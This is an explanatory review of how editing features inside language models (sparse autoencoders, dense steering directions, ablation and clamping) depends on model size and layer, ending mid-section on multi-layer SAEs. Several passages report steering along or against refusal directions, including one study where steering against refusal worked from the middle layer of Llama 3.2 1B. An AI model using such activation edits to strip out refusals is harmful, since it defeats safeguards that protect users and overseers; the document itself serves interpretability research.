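# Editing features inside language models: how the effect varies with model size and layer

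## How features are found and edited, and what the two claims say

A large language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that tracks a concept, such as refusal or the French language, and remove or strengthen it while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. They use these edits to test what a direction does, and some developers use them to correct faults in a model's output. One common claim is that the edits become easier and cleaner as models grow. Another is that each kind of processing happens in particular layers, so an edit to it works only in those layers.

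### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream:

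x after layer n = token embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

After the last layer the model converts this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there until another layer deletes it. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 10 is therefore still in the stream at layer 30, unless a layer in between has cancelled it, and any layer along the way may respond to it.

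Studies that compare models use relative depth, the layer index divided by the number of layers, because the same layer number falls at different points in models of different depth. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, but 48% of the way through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42.

### Superposition

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a model probably represents far more concepts than that. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if every concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

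Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks with artificial data. One network had two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of others. For example, if five directions are spread evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, a feature at strength 1 registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. Rarity limits the interference, since overlapping features seldom occur together, and a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) can filter out small false readings. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear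 how much of this generalises to real networks. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, likewise treat superposition as a useful framework that has counterexamples.

Because concepts' directions overlap, pushing along one also pushes along its neighbours. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, which gives some reason to expect edits with fewer side effects. But larger models may also represent more concepts, and we cannot tell from geometry alone whether the width or the number of concepts grows faster.

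### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations in order to recover the overlapping directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. An encoder takes a residual-stream vector x and computes an activation for every feature in a dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those activations:

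f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

E and D are matrices and b and c are bias vectors. Column dᵢ of D is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions of x. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes nonzero activations, so that a few features account for any one vector, and λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually hold every dᵢ to length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the dᵢ to match, which would lower the sum without making the activations sparser.

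Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for encoder and decoder and left out c. Most later SAEs train the two separately, and many also replace the ReLU. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU SAEs, which zero each activation below a learned threshold and are trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

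No SAE rebuilds its input perfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of undisclosed size. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

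Features have no labels at first, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. To find features related to a particular behaviour, researchers often compare each feature's average activation on texts that show the behaviour with its average on texts that do not, and choose the features with the largest difference.

### Ablating, clamping and steering

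Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and a dictionary has three features: French, with decoder direction (1, 0); cooking, with (0, 1); and law, with (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.5 for each feature, and c is zero. For the vector x = (3, 1), the encoder gives French 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and cooking 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For law the sum is −1.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −3.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The reconstruction x̂ is (2.5, 0.5), and the error, x − x̂, is (0.5, 0.5).

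An edit changes one activation and leaves everything else alone, including the error. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from a company that builds interpretability tools, describes this step: the modified features pass through the decoder, the old error goes back on top, and the model continues through its remaining layers. That amounts to

x′ = x + (new value − fᵢ)dᵢ

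Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, and clamping sets it to a fixed number. Steering adds a constant multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, whatever the current activation. The results differ from token to token. For example, French is inactive on a second vector, (0, 2), so ablating it changes nothing, while steering still adds αdᵢ.

| Edit | Token with French active | Token with French inactive |
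|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Ablate French | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Clamp French to 5 | (5.5, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Steer along French, α = 5 | (8, 1) | (5, 2) |

Ablation does nothing where the feature is absent, and where it is present, a remnant of 0.5 survives in the error. Clamping brings the feature to the same level everywhere, while steering adds the same amount everywhere. Steering the first vector along law instead, again with α = 5, gives (0, −3). Encoding that vector gives law 1.9, but French and cooking both drop to zero because the law direction points partly against each of them. This collateral effect comes purely from overlap. The size of α also has to be judged against the length of the vector, since 5 is more than the length of (3, 1) but would only slightly change a vector a hundred times as long. Lieberum and colleagues found that activation lengths vary by orders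 of magnitude between layers and sites.

The same operations work on real models. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the main effect was a lower logit for a following "s". They also edited several features at once, with one correction term for each. In sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", they moved the features' activations towards the values they take when the other person has a different name, and measured how closely the model's predictions followed. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, changing the predictions this way took fewer and smaller edits than using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In a practical example from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an Alibaba model mixed Chinese into an English answer, and suppressing one Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese and kept the answer. This is a single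 chosen example, without a success rate.

In Goodfire's experience, strengthening one feature was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several features to negative values. Dictionaries often contain near-duplicate features, and the rest of the model may restore what an edit removes, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the feature does nothing.

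### Dense directions

Steering does not require an SAE. A researcher can run the model on two sets of prompts, average the residual-stream vectors of each set at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean of x over set A − mean of x over set B

The result, v, is a dense direction, and adding a multiple of it steers the model just as adding a multiple of dᵢ does. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a gender direction.

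Everything that differs between the two sets ends up in v. Suppose that in the worked example the French prompts average (3, 1) and the English prompts (0, 2). Then v is (3, −1), and steering with it strengthens French but also weakens cooking, because the French prompts happened to say less about food. A French feature from a good dictionary would not have this problem, but it would carry the dictionary's own faults. The SAE may have split French into several narrower features or left part of it in the error. A dense direction has no such gaps because it comes from whole vectors. The SAE's training data also matter. Goodfire found that an SAE trained on chat conversations gave better features for editing a chat model than one trained on web text.

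Findings about dense directions therefore need not hold for SAE features, or vice versa. Dense refusal directions could need less force in larger models while the SAEs for those models split refusal among more features, each with a weaker effect. The reverse could also happen if SAE features became tidier with size only because researchers gave the larger models better dictionaries. Finding a dense direction takes two sets of prompts and some runs of the model, whereas producing the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Covering every layer of a size ladder (a family of models that differ mainly in parameter count) takes far less compute with dense directions, so much of the evidence on size comes from them.

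### What the claim about size says

The claim that larger models are easier to edit covers three things that a study has to measure separately, because a larger model could do better on one and worse on another. Disentanglement is the degree to which each feature stands for one concept and can change without changing others. Required steering strength is the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed change in behaviour, such as refusing half the requests in a test set. Collateral effects are any other changes the edit causes, such as changes in factual accuracy or fluency.

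Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) shows that, even within one model, a test can miss the damage an edit does. The company asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate, and had Claude, another language model, grade each answer for coherence and pirate style. Traces of pirate speech appeared at strength 0.4, and the style shifted fully at about 0.5. Most facts were still right at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4, yet the grade stayed high. Any comparison between models therefore depends on the layer and strength of the edit, and on whether the test could detect the damage.

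Each SAE belongs to one layer of one model, so a larger model has no identical feature to edit, and researchers have to match features by meaning. They also have to choose how many features each SAE's dictionary contains. Gemma Scope offers dictionaries of about 16,000 features for two model sizes, which is 7.1 times the width of the residual stream in the 2B model and 4.6 times in the 9B. Qwen-Scope holds the ratio at 16 for its standard models, so its dictionaries grow with the width of the stream. Either choice can affect comparisons between models, because a dictionary with more features can draw finer distinctions regardless of the model.

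A model's "size" can mean its total parameters, the parameters it uses on each token, or the width of its residual stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, and its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the same number as the dense Qwen3-1.7B. If features are separable because the residual stream has room for them, the extra parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B should help little.

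### What the claim about layers says

Repeating an edit at every layer shows where the edit works, but not whether the processing happens at those layers. Suppose steering towards French works at layers 10 to 18 of a 32-layer model and nowhere else. Those layers may determine the output language. Alternatively, later layers may determine it, with edits before layer 10 fading before they reach those layers and edits after layer 18 coming too late. The coefficient may also have been too small for the longer vectors at some depths. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to intervene on what individual layers add to the sum passed between layers, and not only on the sum itself.

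The effect of an edit may also vary by layer because the quality of the SAEs changes with depth. The features Cunningham and colleagues found were much easier to interpret than those from other decompositions in early layers, but hardly easier in the last one. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance survived. Most of it survived in the first two layers, markedly less in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually more through the rest of the network. If a feature edit fails at layer 3 of that model, the failure may be due more to the SAE than to the layer.

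Goodfire noticed that some features are easy to edit, while editing others that look very similar has little or no effect. It conjectures that the model builds some features up over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only the part built by that point, and later layers would add the rest, which the edit would not affect. If so, a failed edit at one layer does not show that the concept is missing there.

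Many well-known results come from the middle of a model, partly because researchers put their SAEs there. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream at the middle layer because they thought that layer was likely to hold abstract features, and because the residual stream took less compute to work with than the MLP. Goodfire does report that steering benefits from SAEs around the middle, but it gives no layer-by-layer figures.

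### Public collections of SAEs

Few groups can afford to train SAEs for every layer of several models, so comparisons depend heavily on published collections. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models and three layers of a third. Llama Scope covers every layer of a single model, so it can be used to compare layers but not model sizes. Goodfire's SAEs cover the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, but only at one layer, and the company had deprecated its demo interface and API by February 2026.

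*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite that best matches the claim about size. The suite covers Gemma 3 models spanning a hundredfold range of parameter counts, with SAEs for both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model. It has a wider choice of dictionaries at four relative depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%) that are matched across models, so layer 9 of the smallest model corresponds to layer 31 of the largest. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, came out on 19 December 2025.

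The 2026 releases are mostly for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen-Scope covers the most, with seven. Its SAEs for the 27B model use the instruction-tuned version, while the others use base models, so differences between the 27B and the smaller models could come from either size or tuning. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and promised in June to release the weights in the coming months. *REINS-SAE*, a small release accompanying a paper on refusal, adds SAEs for two Qwen3.5 base models.

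| Collection | Models | Layers with residual-stream SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | All (26 and 42) |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 |
| Goodfire, 8B | Llama 3 8B | 19 |
| Goodfire, 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | One intermediate layer |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | All |
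| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | All |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0 to 8 |
| *REINS-SAE* | Qwen3.5 4B (also 2B) | All 32 of the 4B |

Comparisons across collections need more care than comparisons within one, because the teams prepared their activations differently. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma collections and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while Qwen-Scope discards activations with very large norms, but its threshold is not stated. The Qwen Team found these outliers most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, usually at the first token of a sequence, so the filter affects some of its models more than others.

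## The case that an edit works only at certain layers

The strongest version of this view is that every concept has a narrow range of layers in which an edit works, and that an edit outside that range fails even with a better direction or more strength.

Sweeps over layers are consistent with this. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered chat models at each layer in turn, using dense directions for behaviours such as seeking power. In Llama 2 7B, layer 13 of 32 gave the largest effect on many of the datasets. To check whether the datasets that hardly responded needed a different layer, the team repeated the sweep on the worst of them, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all. *TopoSteer* (2026) also used dense directions, in an 8B Llama model. Steering at early layers changed almost nothing, steering at layer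 15 improved performance, and steering at some other layers made it worse than no steering.

Sweeps show that the layer matters, but they don't explain why. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers an explanation and a way to predict the right layer before steering.

### The linear accessibility profile

At the end of a transformer, the model rescales the last residual-stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix U, the output projection, which gives a logit for every token. The vector has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so the same two operations work on any of them. Researchers call this the logit lens. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", they can apply the output projection to the vector after layer 20 and see whether "France" comes first. Billa does this for hundreds of prompts of one type and counts the successes:

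linear accuracy at layer n = share of prompts whose correct token comes first in U · norm(xₙ)

This requires no training. But a low score has two possible causes. The layer may hold no information about the answer, or it may hold the information in a form that the output projection cannot read. To tell them apart, Billa trains a small nonlinear network g at each layer, which corrects the vector before the projection:

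probe accuracy at layer n = the same share for U · norm(xₙ + g(xₙ))

The probe gap is the difference between the two scores. The profile also includes the sensitivity of the final logits to small random changes in the vector. Steering tended to work worse at layers where this sensitivity was high.

The steering test uses dense directions, not SAE features. For geography, for example, one set contains the prompts whose answer is "Spanish" and the other contains the rest. Billa adds the direction to the prompts in the second set and measures the change in the probability of "Spanish".

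### Results on factual and word-completion prompts

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, linear accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five types of prompt, then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Editing at layer 13, the middle of the network and a common default for steering, had almost no effect on any type of prompt.

| Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Peak linear accuracy (layer) | Change in target probability at that layer | Change at layer 13 |
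|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, …") | 78% | 0.71 (24) | +0.157 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 0.69 (23) | +0.239 | +0.006 |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | 62% | 0.51 (24) | +0.386 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 72% | 0.45 (24) | +0.191 | 0.000 |
| Geography | 60% | 0.28 (25) | +0.003 | 0.000 |

Generated text followed the same pattern. Billa built a direction from prompts with the answer "Paris" and prompts with the answer "London". Adding this direction at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 left the continuation unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a 16-layer model, the edit worked at layer 13 and failed at layer 8.

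The evidence in some rows of the table is weaker. The directions came from only four prompts with the target answer for word changes and three for analogies. For geography, the profile indicated the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, although steering worked at layer 22. When Billa left the last layer out of the comparison, the profile identified the best layer for geography too.

The study reports correlations across layers and across concepts. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, linear accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the type of prompt. The study's higher correlations, 0.86 to 0.91 over five models, are across concepts. Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and compared each set's peak linear accuracy with its largest steering effect at any layer. This result predicts which concepts will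 respond to steering, but not at which layers.

Concepts that score close to zero on both measures also raise the correlation across concepts. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Billa describes this as a difference between smaller and larger models. However, the highest value came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smallest of the five, and each figure is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

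Billa's explanation is that the output projection is roughly linear, so adding a direction d to the vector adds roughly the projection of d to the logits. If this raises the target token's logit relative to those of other tokens, the target becomes more likely. One exception supports this explanation. The model's linear accuracy on even and odd numbers was moderate, at 0.27, but steering hardly worked. When Billa projected the steering direction, the token "odd" ranked below 13,000th in a vocabulary of about 256,000. But the explanation leaves out the layers between the edit and the output. That is a fair approximation at layer 23 of 26, but at layer 13 half the network still has to process the edit, and those layers could turn a direction that wouldn't raise the target's logit if projected directly into one that would.

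### Three regimes

Billa uses the two accuracies to sort layers into three regimes. Where probe accuracy is low, the model has not yet represented the concept and no steering method can work. Where probe accuracy is high but linear accuracy is low, the model represents the concept in a form that the output projection cannot read. Dense directions fail at these layers, but Billa suggests that SAE features might succeed. This suggestion is untested, although Billa considers Anthropic's edit of a Golden Gate Bridge feature at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet consistent with it. In the third regime, where linear accuracy is high, dense directions work.

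The evidence for the second regime depends on the probe, and it is doubtful what the probe measures. It reached 100% accuracy on geography, while Gemma 2 2B answered only 60% of the prompts correctly, so it cannot have been reading out the model's own answers on the rest. The probe had probably learned some of the geography itself, in which case a high score at layer 7 shows that the layer contains the country's name, not the answer. Billa also states that all five types of prompt were in the second regime at layer 15, but in the detailed results, probe accuracy for word changes and analogies exceeds 50% only from layers 19 and 20. For those two types, the middle-layer edit may have come before the model had worked out the answer. This would still support the view that edits work only within a limited range of layers, but it would give less reason to expect SAE features to work where dense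 directions fail.

In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering against refusal worked from layer 8 onwards. Billa attributes this to the middle layer already separating harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. But such separation is not enough for steering to work on facts. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear classifier could tell the target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where steering did nothing. The account therefore needs different criteria for facts and refusal.

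### Input features and output features

SAE features show a related split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to patterns in the input from features that change the output. They begin by applying the output projection to a feature's decoder direction and listing the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Call this list L. The input score compares L with the text that activates the feature:

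input score = |T ∩ L| / |T|

T is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, one from each of 20 to 100 sentences. If a feature is active on "primary" and its list L consists of forms of "primary", the score is high.

The output score comes from an edit. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then take the token from L that ranks highest in the model's prediction, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens:

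P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P with the edit − P without it

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any token with an appreciable probability, so the output score is roughly the probability that the edit gives to one of the feature's own tokens.

A layer-8 feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

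To find where each kind of feature occurs, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. When such a feature steered the model, the model often produced words that commonly accompany the feature's top tokens rather than the tokens themselves. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

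Selecting features by output score improved steering. The team counted how many tokens from L appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and 1.1 to 1.4 over those with an output score of at least 0.9. Features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 without any selection, so part of the gain comes from depth and the rest from choosing among the features in those layers. The comparison is partly circular because L also defines the output score.

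AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model grades whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The AxBench paper reported scores for SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues selected features by output score and reached 0.546 and 0.470, and they describe their overall gain as two to three times. But when they reran SAE steering without selection, it scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection itself multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

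The AxBench scores also weaken the idea that only late layers can be edited. After feature selection, layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the model, scored higher than layer 31, which is 74% of the way through. Layer 20 seems to have had fewer useful features, but they worked at least as well as those in layer 31. A researcher who picks features by what activates them could easily conclude that the middle layer does not work, when the problem was the choice of features.

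### The gap between a feature's activation and its effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation data generally cannot determine what an edit will do. As a simplified example, suppose that the activation vectors for all of a researcher's prompts differ in their first coordinate, x₁, while the second, x₂, is always zero. Then "output = x₁" and "output = x₁ + 100x₂" fit the data equally well, but an edit to x₂ changes the output only under the second formula. Edits often move a vector in directions that do not vary across the observed prompts.

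The gradient of the output supplies the missing information, because it measures how the model responds to a small change in any direction. The estimate is

predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit vector · gradient of the output)

Guo and colleagues tested it on SAE features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions from a linear fit to activations were right in 17–35%, partly because the fit used only the last token position and many of the features were active only at earlier ones. In one example, chosen afterwards, Gemma 2 9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on activation evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the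 one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

A feature's effect can also be large but inconsistent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated each feature in many contexts at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the logits changed. Across three SAEs, they had enough data on 10,632 features related to which country a city is in. Only 25 of these changed the logits in one consistent direction. The 13 layers after layer 12 can process the same edit differently in different prompts. Features nearer the output might be more consistent, but the study covers only layer 12. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also concludes that a direction's causal influence depends on its context.

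Monitoring and steering need separate tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports five cases in which a feature passed a causal test for one by a wide margin and scored exactly zero on the test for the other.

These studies give stronger evidence that input and output features are distinct than that each kind occurs at fixed layers. In *From Input to Output* (2026), automatically written descriptions of how SAE features affect the output scored 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. After an AI agent refined the descriptions, both layers scored close to 0.7. Much of the initial difference was therefore due to the difficulty of describing the early features.

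### Whether the output projection favours late layers

The linear accessibility profile and the output score both rely on the output projection, which the model learned for vectors from its last layer. Earlier layers may represent the same information along other directions, in which case both measures would find little there even if edits worked well. Linear accuracy and the effect of steering also both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated.

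Billa addresses the second problem by removing the straight-line trend with layer number from both quantities. The partial correlation that remained was 0.507 over 130 combinations of layer and prompt type, compared with a rank correlation of 0.777 before the correction. When the prompt types were tested separately, the correlation remained significant for four of the five, but not for geography (0.372, p = 0.067). The control is weaker than it looks because both quantities stay near zero for most of the network and then jump, and removing a straight line does not remove a shared jump. Billa also ran an analysis using only layers with linear accuracy above zero, and reports that linear accuracy still tracked the steering effect there while layer number did not, but gives no figure.

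A second check used the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer to convert earlier vectors into the form the output projection takes. This correction raised linear accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70 and made answers readable two to five layers earlier, so the plain projection understates what earlier layers contain. But the tuned lens was worse than the plain projection at identifying which layer to steer, and found the best layer only for geography.

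Neither problem affects the failure at layer 13, because Billa measured that by running the model with the edit in place, without using the logit lens. A more serious limit is that Billa added the difference vector at its natural length at each layer, so a longer vector might have worked at layer 13.

Other experiments show that a layer whose directions are readable through the output projection is not always good for steering. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested dense directions at four depths in small Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on narrow topics. When the directions were passed through the output projection, the resulting tokens became more relevant with depth, up to the last layer. Steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse after it.

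Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, predict good layers without using the output projection. They take pairs of prompts that do and do not call for a concept, compute the difference in activations at the last prompt token, and measure how closely these differences point the same way. Searching only the 15 layers where the differences agreed most cut the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by about 40% on average over three model families. This also supports the view that the choice of layer matters, but the layers with the most agreement need not be late ones.

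SAE features for refusal show the opposite trend to Billa's. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, no coefficient up to 20 was enough for 12% of the features at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22. At layer 24 the text became too incoherent to measure reliably. In Gemma 2 9B the share of features that never reached the threshold rose from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. These coefficients are not relative to the length of the residual-stream vector. If that length grows towards the end of the network, the same coefficient changes the vector proportionally less there, which could explain some of the trend.

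### Comparing the best depths

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between models of similar size. Raj searched every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for the best place to steer seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The table shows these results alongside the others, all as relative depths. Where a study tested only a few depths, the table lists them.

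| Study | Model | Direction and target | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Gemma 2 2B, base | Dense, one-word answers | 0.85–0.92 |
| Tan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Dense, multiple-choice behaviours | 0.54 |
| | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Same | 0.41 and 0.38 |
| | Qwen1.5 14B | Same | 0.53 |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Dense, multiple-choice behaviours | 0.34–0.50 |
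| | Qwen2.5 7B | Same | 0.61–0.68 |
| *Narrow Finetuning* | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B | Dense, fine-tuned topics | 0.50 (of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1) |
| Khan and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | SAE, refusal | 0.77 (of 0.77, 0.85, 0.92) |
| | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | SAE, refusal | 0.48 (of 0.48, 0.86) |

The two dense results for Gemma 2 2B are the most informative pair because they come from versions of the same model and differ by about a third of its depth. Tuning may explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differ in what the later layers have to do. Tan and colleagues asked questions with answers A and B and randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so their direction cannot work by favouring one letter. After the edit, the model still needs some layers to work out which letter matches the behaviour. Billa's direction comes from prompts that share one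 answer, so it can raise that answer's logit directly, even near the end of the network. If this explanation is right, the best depth depends on how much processing remains between the edited concept and the measured output.

The same reasoning fits the SAE results. Arad and colleagues counted specific tokens and found output features mainly in the last third of the network. Khan and colleagues studied refusal, which a model can express in many ways, and found features easier to steer at the earlier layers they tested. The measure and the concept seem to matter more than whether the direction comes from an SAE, although no study in the table varies only one of these factors.

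The best layer also depends on the model. Raj found that the best layers for all seven behaviours fell within five layers of one another in each model, but they were clearly later in Qwen2.5 7B than in the other three models. Robertson and colleagues, who graded open-ended answers, found that different concepts peaked at quite different layers. The shared multiple-choice format may partly explain why Raj, like Tan and colleagues, found so little variation between behaviours. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. But even at layer 20, steering the Qwen model had the opposite of the intended effect on 71% of inputs, so the exact position of its best layer means little.

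Differences in how hard the edits push at each layer could in principle produce all of these peaks. Raj has the best evidence against this explanation, from a separate test that gave every edit a length equal to 20% of the typical residual-stream vector at its layer and measured how steering one behaviour changed the six others. Averaged over the four models, the change was 0.036 at a depth of about 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. The same relative push therefore changed the other behaviours more than twice as much at that depth as at any other tested. But the layer where an edit most disturbs other behaviours may not be the one where it best produces the intended change.

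A feature also does not have to work best at the layer where researchers found it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on layer 50 of 80. Adding the SAE's directions at layer 33 gave better results than adding them at layer 50. The researchers chose layer 33 after seeing this, and they were looking for cases where the model recovers from steering, so the comparison is not a clean test of where steering works best. It does show that a direction can be useful 17 layers before the layer it came from, which is hard to explain if each concept exists only within a narrow range of layers.

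## The case that processing is spread across layers

On the opposing view, the processing of a concept is spread across many layers. Each layer adds a little to the residual stream, several layers push in the same direction, and later layers adjust to what they receive. A layer where an edit works would then be only a convenient place to change a process that runs through much of the network, and an edit at another layer could change it too.

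The view that processing is spread across layers combines two claims that need different evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form together. Because directions persist in the residual stream, finding one at 20 layers does not mean that all 20 helped form it. The stronger claim is that several layers form a feature together, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They edited the residual stream partly because it is a running total of layer outputs, which should in theory reduce the problem.

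### One dictionary for every layer

A researcher who trains a separate SAE for each layer cannot tell directly whether a French feature at layer 10 is the same as one at layer 11. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this problem by training one SAE on residual stream vectors from all layers. Each token passing through a 24-layer model therefore supplies 24 training examples, one per layer. The main experiments used Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B parameters, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream and 32 active features per vector.

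For each feature and token, the team calculated how the feature's activation divides among the layers:

share at layer n = activation at layer n / sum of activations at all layers

The shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over layer numbers, and its variance measures how widely the feature spreads. Models with more layers have larger variances, so the team compared ratios:

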